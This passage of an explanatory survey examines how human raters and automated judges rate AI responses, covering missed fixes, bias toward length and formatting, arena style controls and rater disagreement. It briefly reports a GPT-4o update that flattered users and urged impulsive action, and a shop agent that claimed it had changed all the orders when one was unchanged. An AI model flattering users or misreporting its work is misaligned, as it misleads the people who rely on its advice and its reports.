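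That preference isn't always a mistake, because if both revisions fix the problem, the one written without the complaint may be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem.

| Errors | Revising model | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed revision | Judge preferred the unfixed revision | Tie |
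|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted | Small | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real | Large | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real | Small | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The main figures for real conversations, 34 and 54 percent, count ties as failures. Ties were rare, so leaving them out raises the figures only to 35 and 57 percent. For the large model, the judge chose the unfixed revision almost twice as often as the fixed one.

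### Why the judge missed the fix

The judge could recognise the planted errors when little else differed, choosing the original response over a flawed copy 97 to 99 percent of the time. After two separate revisions, the responses differed in many other ways, and the judge either had more trouble finding the error or gave it less weight.

Some of those other differences were stylistic. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the changes in each revision of a planted error, and revisions based on a complaint had relatively more content corrections and fewer style changes. This is expected, since a model that doesn't know what is wrong can still tidy the wording and layout.

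A further experiment gave both versions the same amount of revision. The large model first revised the flawed response without seeing the complaint. It then revised the result again in two separate versions, one with the complaint and one without it. In the 123 cases where only the version with the complaint fixed the error, the judge preferred that version 34 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the judge is heavily biased toward polish. They may be right, but they didn't measure how polished the responses were, and a second general revision can also improve the content in ways the complaint didn't mention.

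The judge may also miss the same errors as the reviser. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed revision 88 percent of the time if it had fixed the same error itself without help, but 72 percent of the time if it had needed the complaint. The small model chose correctly among its own revisions 68 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge much stronger than the reviser should therefore do well, and a small trial supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed revision 95 percent of the time on planted errors that another reviser, GPT-OSS-20B, fixed only with the complaint.

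### Were these hidden goals or undetected errors?

Most of the complaints in this experiment were about errors rather than hidden goals, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that expressed a personal preference. Their example of such a preference is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model sorted the complaints and kept the 48 percent that it judged would improve the response for anyone who asked the same question. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions found 86 percent correct and 7 percent incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest.

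A judge could in principle have found the remaining problems without knowing anything about the user. The database command, for example, is dangerous whoever runs it. The experiment therefore mainly shows that judges overlook mistakes that a user has noticed, perhaps by trying the response out. Liu and colleagues didn't remove personal preferences, so their comparison is more informative about hidden goals, but it doesn't separate them from ordinary errors.

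The results for real conversations also depend on the model's decisions about which revisions fixed the problem, and those decisions were unreliable. People agreed well with the model about planted errors (kappa 0.81 on 94 revisions) but poorly about revisions from real conversations (kappa 0.24 on 63 revisions). Some real users complained only that the response was wrong, without saying what a correct one would contain.

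Selecting the cases where only one revision seemed to work makes this problem worse, because one wrong label can put a case in that group. If both revisions had fixed the problem in all 1,000 conversations, but the model failed to recognise a fix one time in ten, about 90 conversations would look as if only the complaint had produced a fix.

The judge's choices for the large model are hard to interpret for this reason. It preferred the revision based on the complaint in 32.5 percent of all the real conversations, and in 34.0 percent of the 215 where only that revision had supposedly fixed the problem. The supposed fix made almost no difference, so either the judge didn't notice real fixes or many of the fixes weren't real. With planted errors, where the labels were more reliable, the figure rose from 27 to 55 percent, which suggests that the judge notices some fixes but misses many.

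Nobody has shown that people would do better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small human comparison but found it very difficult because the responses were long and covered many specialised subjects.

### Satisfying conversations that failed

Researchers can often check directly whether an AI agent succeeded. If a customer asks to exchange a shirt, the shop's database shows whether the agent did it. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared such checks with ratings of the conversations. Language models played shop and airline customers, each with an assigned task and personality, and AI agents tried to help them.

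Three people rated 150 of these conversations from 1 to 7. They saw what the customer and the agent wrote, but not the agent's actions or whether the task had succeeded. Their ratings agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79). Of the 40 conversations they found satisfying, meaning a score of 5 or more, 23 had failed (57.5 percent), almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3 percent). In this sample, a satisfying rating therefore did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded. With only 40 conversations, however, the true failure rate among satisfying ones could plausibly be from about 42 to 73 percent.

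The raters were instructed to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and were warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The result shows that satisfaction is a poor measure of success, but not that people would miss the failures if asked to look for them.

Bodhwani and colleagues also included agents in the sample that they had deliberately impaired. One had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, yet its conversations scored 4.64 on average, compared with 4.15 for the same model with standard settings. Each message it wrote could seem helpful even though the conversation ended before it had done anything. These averages come from few conversations, so chance could explain why the impaired agent scored higher.

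### A judge with more information and different instructions

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested automated judges on about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents. One judge played an ordinary shopper and rated how the conversation felt. It didn't see the customer's assigned task or the agent's tool calls (the commands an agent uses to look things up or make changes). The other judge saw both and played a supervisor deciding whether the agent was fit for use.

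AUC measures how well each judge separated successful conversations from failed ones. It is the probability that the judge gave a randomly chosen successful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Rater | What it saw | AUC | Failures among conversations it approved | Failures overall |
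|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Messages | 0.44 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Judge as shopper | Messages | 0.49 | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Judge as supervisor | Messages, task and tool calls | 0.73 | 20.0% | 40.2% |

As in the mutual fund study, the judges' instructions differed along with their information. The supervisor was told to put following company policy first and solving the customer's problem second, while the shopper was asked only about the experience. Even with the same information, the supervisor would probably have predicted success better than the shopper. No other experiment in *GAUGE* gives a judge the task while keeping the instructions and tool calls the same, so the study can't show how much knowing the task contributed to the rise from 0.49 to 0.73.

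The examples suggest that raters who missed a failure could often see what the user wanted. In one conversation, a customer asks the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-necked polyester version. The agent replies that it has made both changes, and the customer leaves satisfied, but one order was left unchanged. Every rater could read the request, but the messages didn't show what had happened to the orders. Even the supervisor, which saw the tool calls, gave this conversation 7 out of 7.

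In another example, the tutor in a maths session works out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then congratulates the student on a total of 165, when the correct total is 330. The human rater gave the session 10 out of 10, although nothing was hidden and multiplying the two numbers would have revealed the mistake. The supervisor gave it 1 out of 7. Of the 31 tutoring sessions that people rated 8 or higher, 12 contained a wrong answer.

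### Good rankings from poor judgments

A judge that is often wrong about single conversations can still rank agents well. The supervisor's average scores put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The agents ranged from small models that succeeded about 30 percent of the time to leading ones that succeeded more than 80 percent, so most pairs were easy to order. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the supervisor ranked the worse one higher in less than 1 percent of pairs.

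Although the shopper couldn't distinguish successful conversations from failed ones, it ranked the agents fairly well. Bodhwani and colleagues list its average score for each agent, and these scores have a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the success rates. The weakest agents were usually also less pleasant to deal with, and averaging over many conversations made that difference visible in the scores. A team that wants to know whether a leading model is better than a very weak one may therefore get the right answer from a judge that has no information about the task or the outcome.

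Close comparisons were much less reliable, as in Google's test of query owners. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the supervisor ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from error in the measured success rates, which have a standard error of 3 or 4 points for most agents. If two agents differ by 3 points, the one with the lower measured rate may actually be better. Averaging the scores of four supervisor judges didn't help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong.

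### When the user can check the result

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the study that best separates knowing the goal from knowing the outcome. Nine AI agents worked on 74 tasks in a web browser, such as booking a stay or comparing products. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played the users. It knew the full original task but asked for help in the words of a particular person, who might leave something out or add a condition. The agent saw only the conversation.

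The simulated user rated the result from 1 to 5 when the agent reported back. On tasks that involved changing something on a website, it rated the result again after seeing what had changed. The first ratings predicted task success with an AUC of 0.62, and the second with an AUC of 0.76. The user's goal was the same both times, so the improvement came from seeing the outcome. The user first judged that 56 percent of the 800 failed attempts at these tasks had succeeded, and this fell to 27 percent after it saw what had changed.

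An outside judge, also GPT-5.6-terra, had an AUC of 0.56, slightly lower than the simulated user's 0.62. The outside judge had also seen the original task, along with the user's profile and the agent's actions, so the gap is not clear evidence that knowing the full need helps. The two differed mainly in their instructions. The outside judge was told to judge the agent against what this person had said and who they were, while the simulated user could also rate the result against the original task, which the success-checking program tested.

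That program sometimes counted a correct response as a failure. One user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent prepared the offer and stopped, and the program marked the task as failed because no offer had gone out. Li and colleagues examined 343 attempts at website tasks that scored lower than when the agent received the original instruction word for word. In 138 of them, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to. A rater who correctly approves of such a stop gets a lower AUC because the rating disagrees with the program's score.

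Users also weren't always happy when an agent succeeded by this measure. Among the 646 attempts that met every requirement of the original task, the simulated users gave the top rating to 63 percent and a rating of 3 or less to 26 percent. Completing the written task is different from fulfilling the user's intent, though it is easier to measure.

Two people also rated 990 of the results without seeing the original task. They agreed more closely with the outside judge than with the simulated user. On a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, their scores were 0.52 and 0.60 with the judge and 0.37 and 0.44 with the user. The judge knew the original task, so the two people shared its position as an outsider but not its information. Li and colleagues don't give an AUC for the two people, so we can't tell whether they were better or worse than the user at recognising success.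 All the users were simulated, and real users might check more carefully or care about other things.

### Responses written for an unstated need

If raters don't know what the user needs, they may give no credit to a response that meets that need. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for a simulated town that tries to guess the need behind a question. Someone who asks where Lin Wei is, for example, may want to know whether she is free to talk, so the assistant looks up whether she is busy before it answers.

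An automated judge that knew the hidden need scored from 0 to 1 how well the responses to 100 questions met it. The assistant averaged 0.80, compared with 0.73 for a version that could look up the same facts but didn't first infer the need. Eight people then rated from 1 to 5 both systems' responses to 50 of the questions. They could see the true state of the town, including whether Lin Wei was busy, but not what the user needed to know.

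| Quality | Assistant that infers the need | Assistant that doesn't | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.49 | 3.37 | 0.48 |
| Awareness of the surroundings | 3.72 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.65 | 3.93 | 0.008 |
| Believability | 3.65 | 3.63 | 0.81 |

The raters saw no significant advantage in the responses written to meet the hidden need, and rated those responses as less accurate. This fits the idea that people can't reward a response for meeting a need they don't know about. But the advantage was small even for the judge that knew the need, and eight raters could easily have missed it.

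The lower accuracy score may also have been deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant says more and that its lookups support a smaller share of what it says. Its responses were nearly twice as long, and raters criticised the unrequested detail in their comments, so these raters did not simply reward length even though they didn't know the goal.

The assistant did much better in an earlier comparison, where eight people preferred it to a plain language model by 1.4 to 1.9 points on all four qualities, including factual accuracy. Those raters couldn't see the state of the town, so they had to take most of its claims on trust. One of them marked it down for plausible details that nobody could verify. The two results can't be compared directly, because the plain model was a much weaker baseline. Neither study included raters who knew the hidden need, so neither shows whether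 people value these responses more once they know what the user was really asking.

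## How much of the preference for polish remains when the rater knows the goal?

Visitors to public arenas judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted. They still favour longer answers and, more weakly, formatted ones. Not knowing the goal therefore can't be the only cause of the preference for polish. It is still unclear how much of the preference it explains, because researchers haven't had requesters and outsiders rate the same responses while varying polish separately from how well the responses fit the request.

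### How a style-controlled ranking works

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI a strength, β. The probability that model A beats model B is σ(βA − βB), where σ is the same function that reward models use. Fitting finds the strengths that best match the votes.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the arena, describes a version that also accounts for style:

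P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02. The four features are then normalised to a common scale. The procedure estimates the strengths and the style coefficients (the γs) together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

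The coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models are equally strong and format their answers alike, the one whose answer is longer by one unit should win 56 percent of the votes (σ(0.249)). If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, one unit is an ordinary difference in length between two answers. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were much smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. An answer one unit ahead on all three would win about 52 percent.

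Suppose model A's answers are always one unit longer than model B's, and A wins 60 percent of the votes. The gap between them in log-odds is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, which leaves 0.16 for strength, so A's expected win rate against B in the style-controlled ranking is 54 percent.

After these adjustments, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

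Length and formatting are hard to separate because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficients for lists, headers and bold text rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, together enough to win an answer 55 percent of the votes. So how much voters seem to care about formatting depends on what else the analysis includes.

### Later figures from people's own requests

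The effect of length changed little over the following months. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis with added terms for emoji and tone and found a length coefficient of 0.238. Tone also mattered, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64 percent of the time, although this raw figure doesn't adjust for which models wrote the answers.

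Arena, as the site is now called, has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same four features for its own votes. But Arena returned its search ranking to the ordinary method, without the style correction, in August 2025 because style affected votes differently when models answered using web search, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

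The most recent estimates come from Compar:IA, a French arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that bold text was associated with 20.4 percent higher odds of winning when the analysis controlled only for formatting. The figure fell to 11.0 percent when it also controlled for length and language. For an answer that would otherwise win 50 percent of the votes, 11 percent higher odds means winning 52.6 percent. Varied vocabulary was also associated with winning, and this association held up better than most under additional controls.

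Some arena visitors are only trying out the models, and they may judge by appearance because they don't need the answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that partly addresses this. Its users chat with a model of their choice, and the application sometimes offers them a second answer from another model to compare. The conversation continues from the answer they prefer, so they have some reason to choose well.

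Length still mattered to these users. The answer on the left won 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. However, 2,000 tokens is a very large difference, and better models may write more. After controlling for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth.

### Users who liked a flattering model

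Users' own ratings can also reward an agreeable tone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company thought training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse.

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI decided to trust the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

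The people in that trial were rating responses to their own requests, so they knew the goal and still approved of the model. The case is weaker evidence about the cause because the update included several other changes.

Like the simulated shoppers described earlier, these users rated the advice before they knew how it would turn out, and they might have rated it quite differently a month later. This explanation fits OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

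### Confident errors and outside raters

The best-known experiment on tone used outside raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

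| Hidden instruction | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about half as many errors in authoritative answers as in ordinary ones, although the researchers found no fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the apparent rise in real errors from 12.5 to 24.6 percent could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

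Not knowing the requester's goal can't explain this result, because a false statement in a news summary is false for every reader. Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they apparently trusted the confident answers more and checked them less, and the requester would be tempted to do the same.

When other crowdworkers rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the scores they gave much less than refusals did. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors similarly got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

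Hosking and colleagues also found that people who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. A checklist can therefore shift ratings away from general impressions even if it contains nothing about the requester. This may partly explain the fall in surface-level reasons that Malaviya and colleagues observed.

### What preference datasets reward

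Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in seven collections of human ratings without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one response in each pair from the other. They then trained a small neural network to represent each difference using about 4 of 32 recurring features, and a language model put the features into words. The researchers held length constant when they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, because earlier work, including a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, had shown that many such collections favour long responses.

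In votes from Arena, using headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a collection in which raters discussed their values with a model, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower. The raters in both collections started the conversations themselves, so they knew what they wanted.

The raters in Anthropic's early data had also written their own messages. They preferred direct advice to a clarifying question by 7 points, even though a question could have brought out missing context. They also rated responses that expressed uncertainty 14 points lower.

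The 19-point figure isn't comparable to the effect of formatting in the style-controlled ranking, though it looks much larger. LMSYS adjusted for the strength of the models, while Movva and colleagues adjusted only for length. If better models also use more formatting, adjusting only for length attributes some of their quality to formatting. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, which leaves conversations where presentation can matter more.

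*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) includes a measure that allows a rough comparison between requesters and outsiders. It calculates how often a simple classifier could predict people's choices from the lengths of the two responses alone, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Collection | Who rated the responses | Choices predicted from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Requesters | 59% |
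| Anthropic's early data | Requesters | 49% |
| MT-Bench | Outsiders | 62% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Outsiders | 51% |

Length doesn't predict outsiders' choices consistently better or worse than those of raters who know the goal. For each group, it helps predict the choices in one collection and is almost useless in the other. If people favoured length mainly because they didn't know the goal, length should predict the outsiders' choices better. But the collections contain different requests and responses, and raters can favour length only where the responses differ in length, so the comparison is too crude to rule out a moderate effect of not knowing the goal.

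### Judges that had enough information

Automated judges can favour polish even when the text contains everything they need to choose correctly. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 models that anyone can download and run as judges on pairs of answers. One benchmark they used, LLMBar, includes pairs in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. On these pairs, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89 percent on easy pairs.

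The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from the judges' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They left the judges unchanged. The probe matched the human label 84.6 percent of the time.

That figure may partly reflect answer length, because always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9 percent on this benchmark. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length, position, formatting and other surface features before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6 percent but stayed above the 50.7 percent that the same procedure gave with randomly shuffled labels.

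A judge's activations depend only on the text it reads, so the text must have contained useful information about which answer was better. The judges' verdicts didn't reflect that information, and giving them more context about the requester would not have addressed this failure. But the probe learned from human labels, so its result doesn't show that the judges had identified the better answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used the information the probe found.

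Removing the activation pattern that carried the judges' preference for length eliminated that bias but did not make the judges more accurate. Their ratings depended no more on content than before, and they agreed with people no more often.

The probe's advantage was largest where length strongly predicted the human label, and it almost disappeared elsewhere. On two other benchmarks, where judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria, the probe did no better than the judges' scores. This fits the idea that surface features distort comparisons between answers more than they distort scores of single answers, but these two benchmarks also differed from the others in language and task.

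### When polish deserves a better rating

Some of the preference for polish is justified. A long answer may explain its reasoning, and headings may help someone find the step they need. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length can remove some credit for real quality along with the bias.

The French arena provides weak evidence that this happens. If formatting only distorted the votes, controlling for it should bring the ranking closer to the models' results on tests of ability. In *What Wins a Vote?*, doing so moved the ranking slightly further from the results of every such test the researchers could use, though the differences were too small to be decisive.

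Whether a particular kind of polish helps also depends on the requester. Movva and colleagues estimate that about 18 percent of the raters in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to lists, even though lists won easily overall. The right tone varies by requester too. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 percent of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to insult them.

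A single coefficient for length or formatting hides these differences. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a more flexible model of Arena votes, which includes each answer's accuracy alongside 13 features of the response and lets the value of each vary with the user and the request. Including accuracy also partly addresses the problem LMSYS raised, since the model no longer attributes the value of a correct answer to its length.

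Requesters may also treat polish as a sign of care, much as outsiders may treat it as a sign that an answer fits the goal. Requesters can't tell from the goal alone whether an answer is true, so they may reasonably trust a polished one more.

Scale AI's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after the analysis accounted for length, formatting and which model wrote them. The company suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thinking, though it says something it didn't measure could be responsible.

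But polish may be a weaker sign of quality once it takes little effort to produce, as discussed in the second section. A language model trained to write well will format a wrong answer as neatly as a right one.

Polish is an unreliable sign of care. Hosking and colleagues used one hidden sentence to make answers sound authoritative, without making them more accurate. In Scale AI's data, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini tended to rank lower. They often returned plain text, but because of how their programming interfaces worked rather than carelessness. Controlling for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

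Some kinds of polish can still be informative despite this objection. Hosking and colleagues found errors in 18.6 percent of the answers written in complex language and 25.0 percent of those in simple language. The samples were too small to confirm the difference, but it suggests that complex language may be a real sign of accuracy, one that the crowdworkers hardly used. Polish also keeps its direct value when it stops being a signal, since clear headings help a reader find things however little effort the writer put into them.

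The length coefficients from 2024 and 2025 are nearly identical, so there is no sign that voters noticed polish becoming less informative and started to discount it. But the coefficients are only eight months apart and come from analyses with slightly different controls.

### A study that would isolate the cause

To find out how much of the preference comes from not knowing the goal, researchers would need three groups to rate the same responses:

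| Raters | What they know about the goal | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed outsiders | Only the request | The total preference for polish when the goal is missing |
| Informed outsiders | The request and the requester's written statement of what they need | How much of that preference the statement removes |
| Requesters | Everything they know about their own need | What the statement fails to convey, and how much preference for polish remains |

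People with real tasks would write down what they need before seeing any responses. Each request would then get four responses: polished and plain versions of one that fits the need, and polished and plain versions of one that doesn't. Outside raters would read either the statement of need or an irrelevant text of the same length, assigned at random, so that extra reading alone can't explain a difference in ratings. All raters should have the same time and instructions.

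The most informative comparison is between the plain response that fits the goal and the polished one that doesn't. Suppose uninformed outsiders prefer the polished response in 55 percent of these comparisons, informed outsiders in 35 percent and requesters in 30 percent. A written statement of the goal would then remove 20 of the 25 points that separate uninformed outsiders from requesters. Requesters know their own goal, so ignorance of it could not explain the 30 percent of comparisons in which they still prefer the polished response.

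The remaining preference for polish could still come from slips. A pair in which the polished response also fits the goal better would help distinguish slips from a liking for polish, because only slips would reduce votes for the polished response there. To separate a liking for polish from trust in it as a sign of accuracy, the researchers could ask the requesters to rate the responses again after using them.

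The hardest part would be changing the polish without changing anything else. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 percent, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. A safer method would be to write the content first, have a model rewrite only the style, and ask independent readers to confirm that both versions make the same claims. Nearly 400 independent comparisons in each group would be enough for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 40 percent.

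Arena once collected part of this evidence. In its early video contests on Discord, people could vote on videos that someone else had requested. Arena published one ranking from all the votes and another from the requesters' votes alone, but dropped the separate ranking in March 2026, by which time only requesters could vote. The older votes would allow a comparison of requesters and outsiders on the same pairs, but nobody varied the polish of the videos, and the outsiders never learned what the requester had in mind.

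## Do raters disagree because they imagine different requesters?

Raters sometimes disagree because they imagine different requesters, but other causes seem more common. In the most detailed count of disagreements about AI responses, researchers traced about a fifth to underspecified requests and more than that to the length of the responses. The researchers didn't ask raters whom they had in mind, so the share caused by imagining different requesters could be higher.

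Two raters who disagree about the coffee responses from the first section could have at least four reasons:

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Different guesses about the requester | One pictures a healthy person and the other someone with high blood pressure | Telling both who asked |
| Different tastes | Both picture the same person, but one likes warm prose and the other likes short answers | Finding out which style the requester wants |
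| Different strictness | Both find the warm response fairly good, but one gives it 3 out of 5 and the other 4 | Asking for comparisons instead of scores |
| Mistakes | One overlooks the warning about caffeine | More time, or a second reading |

Having people rate the same thing twice helps identify mistakes and unstable opinions, because differences between people can't explain why one person gives two different answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of them. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would pass this test, even if everyone else takes it to mean "informative".

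The rating form can also create disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters often have to choose one answer on the form even when they find two equally reasonable. Two raters with the same view may then choose different answers.

### Two raters who agree for the wrong reason

Raters can also agree and both be wrong about what the requester wanted. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses, and each picks the better-formatted response in all but 5. If those 5 pairs are different for each rater, they disagree on 10 pairs and agree on 90, even if the requester didn't care about formatting.

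| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 5 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 5 | 45 |

Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Each rater picks A half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which researchers usually consider strong.

Now suppose the requester prefers the better-formatted response in only 40 of the pairs, and the raters' exceptions all fall among the other 60. Each rater agrees with the requester on 45 pairs, made up of those 40 and the rater's own 5 exceptions. If the requester also picks A half the time, each rater's kappa with the requester is (0.45 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1, slightly worse than chance. A third rater who always chose what the requester wanted would have the same kappa of −0.1 with each of the other two, so a company that screens raters by how well they agree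 would drop the only one who chooses what the requester wants.

Raters could match many real labels by looking only at the surface form of the responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, predicted the labels in five public collections from surface form alone. They matched 55 to 67 percent of the labels, including 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. Good answers may also look better, so this doesn't mean the labels were wrong.

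Automated judges often share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for correlated errors gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

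A low kappa can be misleading too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14. When nearly all the answers are the same, people would agree most of the time by chance, so even a few disagreements lower kappa a great deal.

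### A count of the causes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of ratings of responses to open-ended requests, most of which came from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four people compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference.

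Raters preferred different responses in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers then read samples of these divided pairs and assigned each disagreement one or more causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
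| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). In one response the AI described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. A rater who pictures someone practising database commands will prefer the command prompt, while a rater who pictures someone playing a game may prefer the description.

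The samples were small, so the 20 percent for underspecified requests could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 percent. The categories are also hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues attribute disagreements about length to individual taste. In one example, a 356-word response and a 53-word response discussed whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. But a rater might choose the short one because they picture the requester standing in a shop. The researchers themselves say disagreements about complexity arise when responses suit users with different backgrounds and goals.

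If every disagreement about length or complexity came from picturing different people, unclear intent could account for as much as 68 percent (20 + 38 + 10) of the disagreements in MultiPref. The share would be lower if some pairs had more than one of these causes. To narrow this range, researchers would have to ask the raters whom they pictured.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can identify pairs of responses that divide raters. An ideal model would give the two responses similar scores when raters disagree and very different scores when nearly all of them prefer one. The standard reward models they trained had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means guessing, and two larger existing models had AUCs of 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's choice made little difference. With one score per response, a model can't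 distinguish two responses that everyone considers equal from two that each have strong supporters.

Models that predicted a range of scores for each response were better at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.65 for the researchers' own versions. They were about as good as the standard models at predicting which response people preferred. The best of them would still rank a pair that raters disagreed on below one they agreed on about a third of the time.

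An automated judge also usually named a winner when people disagreed, doing so in 74 percent of these pairs in MultiPref and 57 percent in HelpSteer2. When people agreed, it named a winner in 73 and 65 percent of pairs, respectively. On a separate set of underspecified requests, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 to those that asked what the user meant. These scores may be fair when one answer can cover every meaning, but they penalise asking a question that the requester could have answered in a few words.

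### Seeing the same things but choosing differently

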